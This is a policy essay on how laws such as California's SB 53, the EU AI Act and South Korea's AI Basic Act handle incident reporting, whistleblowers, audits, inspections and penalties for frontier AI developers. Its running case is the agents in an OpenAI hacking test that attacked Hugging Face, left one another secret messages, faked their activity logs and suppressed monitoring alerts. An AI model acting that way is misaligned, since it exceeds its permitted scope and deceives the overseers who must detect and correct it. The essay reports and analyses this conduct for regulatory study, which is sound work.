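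Commission officials checked the risk assessment of Temu, an online marketplace, by buying goods on the site. They found that customers were very likely to come across unsafe products, including baby toys. Temu's assessment had relied on general information about the industry, and in July 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Temu had not properly assessed the risk.

Deciding whether a mitigation works took far longer. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and issued preliminary findings on its addictive design two years later. TikTok had screen-time limits and parental controls, but officials thought users could dismiss the limits too easily and that the company should change the design itself, for example by disabling infinite scroll. TikTok rejected the findings. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, did not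 involve such questions, since it concerned misleading account badges, an advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

The harms in the TikTok and Temu cases happen every day, so the Commission had usage data on TikTok and could place as many test orders on Temu as it liked. But officials judging whether a developer can contain an escaped agent would have only drills and near misses as evidence.

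The DSA now covers some AI directly. In January 2026 the Commission opened a case over Grok, a chatbot built into X, after people used it to make sexualised images of real people. If an AI system is part of a very large platform, the July regulation makes the DSA's assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for examining it. But officials need the company's consent to use what they learn under one law to enforce the other, so a company under investigation could keep useful evidence from the officials enforcing the other law.

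The same regulation bans AI systems that produce such images without consent, and divides responsibility much as Calabresi would. From 2 December 2026, a provider breaks the ban if its system is meant for this purpose, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly produces the images and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make the images. The provider can build one filter that covers every user, while the deployer controls only what it uses the system for.

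### Cloud providers and infrastructure operators

California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have imposed duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the company would have had to identify the customer, assess what the customer was doing and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using promptly. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report any that trained large models with potential for malicious hacking.

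Cloud providers can take on some duties at little cost because their billing records show how much computing power each customer uses. For example, a customer using 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues propose using such information to check developers' reports. However, an agent hacking a hospital may use no more computing power than one answering customers' emails. Google also trains its models in its own data centres, so a duty on its cloud business would amount to Google checking itself.

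Operators of critical infrastructure already have planning duties that apply whoever the attacker is. Companies running the more important parts of the North American power grid must test their plans for responding to cyberattacks at least every 15 months, though a tabletop discussion counts as a test. The EU's NIS2 directive requires hospitals, utilities and others to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures and to warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident. The AI Act's high-risk rules, by contrast, cover the AI a water company uses to run its pumps, not AI used to attack them.

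A planning duty achieves little without inspection, as American water utilities show. A 2018 law requires every system serving more than 3,300 people to assess its risks, write an emergency plan and certify both to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every five years. In May 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September violated the law's basic requirements, and some had never changed their default passwords. Many of these utilities are small, and a water company or hospital that could in theory prevent harm at the lowest cost may still lack the $50,000. In that case, a duty without a grant would mostly produce violations.

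### Duties on the state

Public agencies also have planning duties. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess catastrophic risks, including those from emerging technologies. The department must also add a strategy for protecting civilians to federal emergency plans and test that strategy in an exercise. The research organisation RAND published the assessment, which covers six hazards, including AI, in October 2024. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that federal guides for responding to cyberattacks also cover AI systems. California's agency has proposed emergency powers for the state.

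No one can fine the Department of Homeland Security for writing a poor strategy. Americans can sue a federal agency for inaction, but in a 2004 case about off-road vehicles on public land in Utah, the Supreme Court limited such suits to specific steps that the law requires. A judge might order an agency to produce an overdue plan but would be much less likely to order a better one. Congress also has little power to command the state and local officials who would handle most of an emergency response, so it usually attaches planning conditions to grants.

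The EU's AI Act goes a little further by allowing fines on public bodies. *Article 99 Penalties*, published by Mishcon de Reya, lets each member state decide how far to fine its own public authorities. Springlex's *Article 100 Administrative fines on Union institutions, bodies, offices and agencies* lets the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent watchdog, fine EU institutions up to €1.5 million for prohibited uses of AI. These fines only move public money from one account to another, though the embarrassment of being fined may matter more.

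Public bodies must also assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it, and plan what to do if harm occurs. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that national authorities may go beyond this minimum, whereas the Act largely fixes what they can demand of providers. A government could therefore hold itself to a stricter standard than it imposes on companies. But it has little incentive to do so, because the Act's main list of fines omits this duty and public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

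Nuclear regulators can close a plant over failings in the surrounding counties' emergency plans, so its operator has a strong reason to help them prepare. A similar rule for AI might bar a dangerous test until the developer and the responsible agency had rehearsed their response to an AI escape together. But an unwilling agency could then block the test by refusing to take part, a power Suffolk County nearly had over the Shoreham nuclear plant.

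### Regulating developers or regulating uses

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who campaigned against SB 1047, compares an AI model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or a guided bomb. He would regulate the blender and the bomb, because the maker of the motor cannot know what its customers will build. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue similarly in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model helping to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketing department from a thief. They say that someone with that context, such as an email provider that checks links, is better placed to stop the fraud.

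People who would put most duties on developers reply that some harms, like the Hugging Face attack, involve no user. They also say that a malicious user knows the context and wants the harm to happen, so the law can punish him but cannot rely on him to take precautions. Finally, they argue that one developer can add a safeguard that protects 10,000 customers, each of which would otherwise have to build its own.

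The other side answers that a developer's safeguards fail once people can download a model and strip them out, and that safeguards also obstruct legitimate users, such as a hospital's security staff looking for flaws in its own network. But the problem with downloadable models is also a reason to put duties on developers. If nobody can add a dependable safeguard after release, the developer's decision to release is the last chance for a single company to prevent the misuse.

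Much of the disagreement over who should bear duties comes from people thinking of different harms. An employer whose AI system rejects applicants unfairly is the obvious party to regulate, though the developer should have to disclose what the system does badly. Only the developer can secure its own tests. Misuse by customers is the hardest case because each party has only part of the information. A business knows what its employees should be doing with a model, while the developer can notice that 40 accounts with different names are probing the same hospital.

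## Can outsiders tell whether a plan is followed?

A regulator can't observe whether a developer is following its own plan as directly as the developer can observe suspicious accounts on a model it runs. The regulator depends on company reports, warnings from staff, findings by a paid auditor, or its own inspections.

Outsiders sometimes cannot even tell which companies must have a plan, because the legal threshold depends on how much computing power a company uses, and companies seldom publish this. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. The count was probably too low, since Anthropic had already written a compliance framework for SB 53.

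### Reports by the company

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, in the copy at AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
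3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested it against the fourth in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, so deception was uncertain. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, so the agents' conduct arguably fell outside what it was meant to elicit. The condition about catastrophic risk looked hardest to meet, because almost any gain in ability raises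 that risk a little and this incident had caused limited damage.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The best evidence of deception came later that month, when outside investigators reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That is close to the plain meaning of deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The last condition is still arguable. Hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered on an outside company, and the Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight. But the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test, which is far less serious than killing 50 people. The office has kept to a narrow reading, and its spokesperson told Mission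 Local that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the fourth category is circular. Officials want a report so that they can judge whether an incident points to a greater risk, but the company has to report the incident only if it already points to one.

Outsiders would not have learned much from a report anyway. The state's form has to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not have to include how the company found out or whether anyone had seen earlier warnings. OpenAI voluntarily published far more than that. So did Anthropic and Meta when they disclosed similar breakouts, none of which triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the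 AI law it once fought*.

New York and Illinois use the same definition as California, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped. Both the definition and the deadline matter. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and the attack on Hugging Face began six days later. The last column below supposes that the law had required OpenAI to report that discovery.

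| | What a developer must report | Deadline | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 20 July |
| New York and Illinois | The same | 72 hours in most cases | 8 July |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches that injure nobody | Two to 15 days; five for a cybersecurity breach | 10 July |
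| California's November proposal | A wider range of safety incidents | 48 hours | 7 July |

Under every deadline except California's current one, a report would have reached officials before the attack. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, the day the report would have been due under the November proposal that CalMatters describes. But SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a test, so an early report would only have informed the office. According to the Governor of California, the recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and would require companies to have independently verified procedures for shutting down their models.

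Wider reporting would add to officials' workload. If five developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, the state would receive more than one report a day, and most would probably describe an agent that staff stopped quickly. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first, with a full account later or when officials ask for one, and aggregated reports for less serious events. They also want an agency to be able to adjust the list, since events that are surprising now may become routine within a year.

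The deadlines also run from discovery, so a developer that searches its logs every day can face deadlines that a developer that never looks would avoid. In September, OpenAI disclosed that it had reviewed its models' behaviour and found that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, CBS News reports. A law that penalised such findings would discourage developers from looking for them. American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, which never learns their names from the report. An AI version would be harder to keep anonymous, because there are thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier laboratories.

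California also receives periodic summaries of each large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. These could reveal a problem before any incident, and they cover models that the company never releases. But the Act sets no standard for how thorough an assessment must be, so a company that investigates less has less to report. The public cannot request the summaries, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. The Act expressly lets the state share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not cover these summaries. Arnold and Llerena think the omission is a mistake, because early signs of a national security problem are most likely to appear in internal use.

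Legislators cannot tell from outside how well any of this works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, though there may be very few under the present definition of an incident.

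### Insiders

OpenAI staff saw agents breaking the rules in late May, about six weeks before the attack. A whistleblower could in principle have told the state then.

SB 53 protects some of these people. It bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

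Under the Act, once an employee shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform directors and officers about reports every quarter, except those whom a report accuses.

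Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the Act with creating a secure channel and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights, but objects to how much it leaves out. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* attributes the gaps to late concessions that limited coverage to select safety staff. Opponents had written to legislators objecting strongly to the early draft, but it is unclear who negotiated the final wording. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the people involved.

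The word "illusion" overstates the problem in one respect. California's general labour law already protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government, and LawAI points out that SB 53 added new legal requirements that companies can violate. An engineer outside the safety team is therefore protected when reporting that the company has broken its framework, missed a reporting deadline or misled the public. The narrowing matters when a company is doing something dangerous but legal. Only covered employees are protected when they report that, and only if the danger amounts to a catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a significant danger to even one person.

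Someone on call at OpenAI on 27 June who thought the test should stop would probably have been a covered employee, since the job was to respond to such alerts. But continuing the test may not have broken any rule in the framework, and few people would have been sure that a test of hacking skill threatened catastrophe. The employee would have faced much the same threshold that later kept the attack itself off the state's list.

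SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although companies often hire contractors to attack a model's safeguards or evaluate its dangers, work that reveals a weak plan. The November recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees. Former employees matter because people often speak only after they leave, when a company may still be able to penalise them. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned.

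The maximum state penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The risk that the employee will sue for damages and legal fees is a stronger deterrent. A more serious weakness is that an employee might risk their career to give a warning that no official could act on. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

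Some critics think the whistleblower protections already go too far. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* argues that the protections have "serious side-effects" and traces their popularity to the AI laboratories' founding belief that their work was potentially catastrophic. The protections could plausibly encourage secrecy, because a company that expects its staff to report its mistakes may let fewer of them see the alerts, leaving fewer people able to catch a problem.

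### Paid checkers

An auditor has access that a regulator lacks, but the company under audit usually pays for the work. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) checked how honest the reports were by sending independent technicians to repeat the measurements. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot from chimneys, but the technicians found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit.

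The economists then ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. About half kept the old system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. For the rest, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

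Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked for both groups of plants reported more truthfully at the plants in the new system, so incentives, not the auditors' character, explain most of the difference. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. The regulator later adopted random assignment as policy.

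The study is much stronger evidence than most of what exists on planning rules, because chance determined which plants got the new system. Its main limitation is that the changes were introduced together, so we can't tell from the results whether random assignment would have worked without the central pool or the repeat measurements.

If California assigned auditors, as the governor's advisers suggest, it might relieve some of the "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described in October. But the advisers' proposed surcharge on audit fees implies that the companies would still pay. California would then be copying Gujarat's assignment of auditors but not its payment arrangement.

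Pressure on AI evaluators may also come from their need for access to models and staff, which the companies control. METR needs this access even though it has long declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so a central pool would not remove the pressure Saurous described. OpenAI, for example, limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so the investigation could not cover the warnings in May or judge the company's response. A state that assigned evaluators would also have to set the scope of their work. Otherwise, companies could accept any evaluator and negotiate over the questions.

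Repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy in AI audits. A technician in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the two readings. An Illinois auditor's finding that a developer "substantially complied" with its framework is a judgement, and a second auditor who disagreed would not prove that the first was dishonest. But some parts of an AI audit produce numbers that can be checked. A second team could rerun a sample of a developer's safety tests, or use the logs to recalculate how long staff took to stop each run. A state that wanted honest audits could start with these checks, and developers whose frameworks make measurable promises would be the easiest to check.

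Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors. With perhaps four qualified evaluators, random assignment would weaken the relationship between an evaluator and a laboratory but not end it. An evaluator would return to the same laboratory about every four years on average, and in between would meet its staff at conferences or consider it as a future employer.

### Direct inspection

The state can also investigate directly. California's main tool is the subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. Attorney General Rob Bonta sent one to OpenAI at the end of September 2026 as part of an inquiry into incidents beyond the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information and had notified the affected organisations.

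Seven weeks later, the California Attorney General's Office sued, accusing OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state says the few dozen redacted messages it received were external and described only selected incidents in general terms. Emails to outsiders show little about what staff knew and when, and the two sides' accounts of this conflict. The complaint states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the activity.

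OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and had created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can hold several helpful meetings and still withhold the internal messages most useful to a prosecutor. Its lawyers would normally advise it to be careful with those messages once a lawsuit seemed likely.

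Subpoenas have two limits as a way to check whether a company follows its plan. If the company resists, the attorney general has to ask a judge to enforce the demand, which takes time. A subpoena also has to describe the material requested, so it works best when investigators already know that something happened. Bonta's inquiry followed OpenAI's own disclosures, without which he would have had little idea what to ask for.

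The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States, where they can walk into the control room and read the logs without waiting for a disclosure. No American official has a comparable post in an AI laboratory. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services enter a developer's premises, demand its records or test its models, whereas the European Commission can now demand records and test models. Federal testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine models only by agreement with the companies, and their tests would not reveal that someone had ignored an alert.

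Sending more inspectors would not be enough. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second experiment in Gujarat by the same four economists, in which the regulator inspected a randomly chosen group of plants more often. Those plants complied only slightly better, probably because officials were already choosing to visit the worst polluters, so the extra random visits mostly reached plants that polluted less. An AI inspectorate would need people who could recognise a suspicious test environment, and LawAI doubts that either California agency has enough of that expertise yet.

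### Incidents the developer has not noticed

Self-reporting cannot reveal a problem the company has not discovered. Other sources might help, depending on whether any employees saw signs of it. Before the Hugging Face attack, individual employees had seen agents exchanging messages, reaching the internet and taking over a service, but the company had not connected these events. A well-protected employee or an inspector who talked to several teams could have made the connection. If nobody inside had seen anything, a whistleblower would have had nothing to report.

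An auditor could find a missed incident in the logs, but not easily. Suppose a developer had 10,000 alerts in a year and its staff wrongly dismissed five. An auditor who re-examined 200 alerts at random would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one, and would have to re-examine about 3,700 for a 90% chance. Choosing alerts that involve internet access or several agents would improve the odds if the missed incidents resemble the ones people already worry about.

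The logs may be unreliable, since agents in the July attack falsified some of theirs. OpenAI has also said that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts. Its November research found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Auditors and inspectors would therefore need records that the agents cannot alter, such as traffic logs kept by a separate network provider.

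Even inspectors who work on site every day can miss a serious fault. In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the pressure. The damage had developed over several years while federal inspectors were stationed at the plant. The operator had also given the regulator false information about its earlier inspections of the lid, so two of the four sources, on-site inspectors and the operator's own reports, both failed.

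So far, victims and unrelated third parties have the best record of detecting problems. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Reuters journalists connected OpenAI to a hijacked German website that the company had not disclosed. According to California's complaint, both OpenAI and third parties have identified similar attacks by OpenAI's agents since the Hugging Face attack.

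SB 53 lets members of the public, as well as developers, submit incident reports through the state's confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But the Act requires Cal OES to review developers' reports and only permits it to review the public's. A victim who files a report must also explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which is nearly impossible without knowing whose model was responsible.

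The state could do more with an incomplete report than the victim could. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it had detailed records of the attack but no suspect. An office with the right powers could have sent the times and network addresses to every large frontier developer and asked whether any of its machines had made those connections. The answers might have been inconclusive, since agents can route an attack through other people's computers. But there are few enough developers that the office could have asked them all in an afternoon, and OpenAI did not recognise its link to the attack until 20 July.

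## Can sanctions work before harm occurs?

Discovering a breach changes what developers do only if they expect to be penalized for it. After an accident, a court can base the penalty on the damage. A breach of a preventive duty may cause no damage, so legislators have to decide in advance what the penalty for violating a plan should be.

The economist Gary Becker set out the usual method in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a law required the developer in the earlier example to run its cyberattack tests on physically separate machines, and ignoring the law would save it $15 million. If the state has a 30% chance of noticing, a 50% chance of suing if it notices, and a 60% chance of winning if it sues, the developer has a 9% chance of being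 fined. The fine would have to exceed about $167 million to deter the developer.

That sum is large, but a company worth $500 billion could pay it, unlike the damages for a $10 trillion disaster. A preventive fine only has to outweigh the money saved by skipping a precaution, adjusted for the chance of going unpunished. So in principle, sanctions can work better before a catastrophe than after one.

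Companies that break these duties may be likely to escape sanctions. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages. The company has also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the law requires, so neither case is clear evidence of a violation.

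### The maximum penalties

| | Maximum penalty | Who imposes it | Start and grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation, depending on severity | A court, if the attorney general sues | 1 January 2026; no grace period |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | A court, if the attorney general sues | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | The same as New York | A court, if the attorney general sues | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
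| EU | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The European Commission | 2 August 2026; developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| South Korea | 30 million won, about $20,000 | The science ministry | January 2026; the ministry is generally deferring fines for at least a year |

The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists the European figures, and National Law Review (2026) lists the Illinois ones. New York's legislature originally chose penalties ten times as high, at $10 million and $30 million, according to PYMNTS. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that when the governor signed the Illinois law, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said "one could argue that $3 million is not enough".

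Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, or roughly $766,000 a minute. The next table compares each maximum with that revenue and with two hypothetical gains from breaking the law: the $15 million saved on test machines, and $1 billion from releasing a model before its safeguards are ready.

| Maximum penalty | Time Alphabet takes to earn it | To outweigh $15 million | To outweigh $1 billion |
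|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Under 2 seconds | More than 750 fines | More than 50,000 fines |
| California | 78 seconds | 16 violations, all punished | 1,001 violations, all punished |
| New York and Illinois | 78 seconds, then 4 minutes for each later violation | 6 violations, all punished | 335 violations, all punished |
| EU, based on the whole group's turnover | 11 days | A 0.12% chance of the maximum fine | An 8.3% chance of the maximum fine |

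A single California penalty would not deter a developer from skipping the machines even if the state caught and fined every violation, because the fine is smaller than the money saved by not buying them. The EU's maximum fine could deter Alphabet even if the Commission caught very few breaches. Fines tied to a percentage of revenue are a weaker deterrent for smaller developers. A developer with $500 million in revenue faces a maximum of €15 million, so it would have to be nearly certain of paying the full fine before buying the machines for that reason alone.

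These are maximum penalties, and in California and New York the amount depends on the severity of the violation. A judge might well treat ignoring a precaution as a minor violation if nobody was hurt.

California's total also depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 does not specify. Another California law, on labelling AI-generated content, treats each day of non-compliance as a separate violation with a $5,000 penalty (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*). If SB 53 also counted violations daily and kept its $1 million maximum per violation, a year without the promised machines could cost $365 million. A 5% chance of paying that amount would outweigh the saving.

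### Reputation, government contracts and personal liability

Firms caught breaking the rules can lose more than the fine. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied the share prices of British financial firms after regulators announced penalties. The firms lost nearly nine times as much value as they paid in fines when the misconduct had hurt their customers or investors, but their shares did not suffer when it had hurt third parties.

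An escape like the one that hit Hugging Face mostly hurts third parties. Hugging Face was not buying the model that attacked it, and OpenAI's customers could keep using ChatGPT. Reputation might matter more if customers began to doubt that a company could keep its agents out of their systems. AI companies also compete for researchers, some of whom care strongly about safety, and a share price study would miss much of reputation's effect on recruiting.

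Losing government business can cost a company far more than a statutory fine, but officials can impose this penalty for the wrong reasons. The Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic, for example, barred military contractors from using the company's technology in military work. California Insider's *Newsom Signs Order Requiring AI Companies to Prevent Misuse* reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked the label on 26 March 2026. Governor Newsom told California's chief information security officer to review such federal labels, so that state agencies could keep buying from companies that Washington had labeled improperly.

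SB 53's penalties apply to companies, so shareholders pay them, while an executive who approved a shortcut may still earn a bonus for releasing a model early. American food law can also hold managers criminally liable. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a national supermarket chain, because rodents had contaminated food in a Baltimore warehouse. His fine was only $250, but the conviction gave him a criminal record. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he meant any harm. The Court held that managers with the power to prevent violations have a duty to do so, which includes setting up preventive measures.

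A similar rule for AI would give a senior executive a strong reason to find out who can stop a test at 3 a.m. It might also discourage capable people from taking jobs that make them accountable for safety.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has the smallest fine in the table but some of the strongest powers. It covers "high-performance" AI, defined as models that are trained with at least 10^26 operations, use cutting-edge technology, and could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and monitor for safety incidents.

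South Korea's AI law applies to foreign companies whose systems affect Korean users. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that a company without a Korean office must appoint a local agent if it passes any of these thresholds: total revenue above 1 trillion won (about $660 million), AI revenue above 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in Korea. The agent is legally responsible for answering the government's questions and handling safety reports.

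According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, South Korea's science ministry can carry out inspections and order a company to correct a violation or suspend a service. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists the only three grounds for fines: failing to give users the required notice about AI, failing to appoint a local agent, and disobeying a corrective order. A developer that assesses its risks badly therefore cannot be fined for this until it disobeys an order to improve.

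The maximum fine is too small to give the order much force. A service earning 10 billion won a year takes in that amount in about 26 hours. If the ministry suspended the service for a month, ignoring the order and paying the fine once would cost less than obeying. Most companies would probably obey anyway, since few want an open fight with the government of a market they depend on, but the fine gives them little additional reason to do so.

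The ministry is mostly not using even these powers in 2026. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that the ministry will defer investigations as well as fines for at least a year, except in exceptional cases. Korea is deliberately starting with guidance, which is a sensible way to introduce an unfamiliar law to thousands of companies, but the few companies capable of training a high-performance model need the extra time less.

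### Raising the pressure in steps

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, gives the main theory of how to combine guidance with punishment. A regulator should first try to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning, then imposes a penalty, and finally suspends the company's operations or takes away its licence. The regulator eases off when the company starts to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom.

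Persuasion takes few resources, and a company that isn't expecting a lawsuit will share more of what it knows. But persuasion works better when the company knows that the regulator can impose tougher sanctions. A regulator whose only sanction is drastic will hesitate to use it over a modest breach, and companies will know this. If a regulator can impose only small fines, a determined company can treat them as a business expense.

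| | Persuasion | Warning | Penalty | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Missing | Missing | Up to $1 million, by lawsuit | Missing |
| New York | The new state office can issue rules | Missing | Up to $3 million, by lawsuit | Missing |
| Illinois | An auditor can recommend improvements | Missing | Up to $3 million, by lawsuit | Missing |
| EU | Compliance dialogues | Formal requests to take corrective measures | Up to 3% of turnover | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
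| South Korea | Guidance during the grace period | Corrective orders | Up to 30 million won | Suspension orders |

"Missing" means that the AI law itself does not provide the step. California's attorney general can send a warning letter, but SB 53 sets no deadline for an answer and no consequence for ignoring it. The Act's penalty section, as published on Public.Law, provides only for a fine. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which cannot penalise anyone. The attorney general can sue but does not automatically see the reports.

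New York and Illinois bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which resembles a power to suspend. But the sanction in the New York State Senate's text is $1,000 a day, which the office can impose only after notice and a hearing. A developer that never filed would owe $365,000 a year, which Alphabet earns in about half a minute, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs.

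The EU has all four steps and a penalty large enough to matter. However, the Commission has so far mostly used the lower steps, and its power to demand compliance may not cover the Act's safety duties.

Ayres and Braithwaite's approach is dangerous when one breach could be disastrous, because a company that expects a warning first can effectively break a rule once without penalty. That does little harm if the company has published a framework late, but a great deal if it has connected its hacking tests to the internet. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argue in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that a regulator may have to start with its most severe sanctions where the risk is catastrophic. Braithwaite also presumes that regulators should start with persuasion, but accepts that serious danger can override this presumption. A statute could require a warning first for paperwork violations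 and allow immediate action for containment violations.

### Corrective orders and injunctions

Orders can prevent harm more directly than fines because they require a company to take specific steps, whereas fines penalize past conduct. A corrective order might give a developer ten days to remove every internet connection from its test machines. If the developer missed the deadline, the regulator would only have to prove that a connection remained, without arguing again about whether the developer's preparedness plan was good enough.

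An injunction does the same through a court. A judge can punish disobedience as contempt, with fines that grow each day until the company complies, and can raise the fines until obeying is cheaper than paying them. SB 53 does not provide for injunctions. New York's original bill did, but the final version lets the attorney general seek only penalties. A state that wants an injunction therefore has to rely on general law, as California does in its suit against OpenAI.

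Courts apply a strict test for orders issued before a trial. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's sonar training because it might injure whales. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. That test governs federal courts, but a legislature could write a lower threshold into its own statute to allow earlier intervention.

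### California's proposed shutdown power

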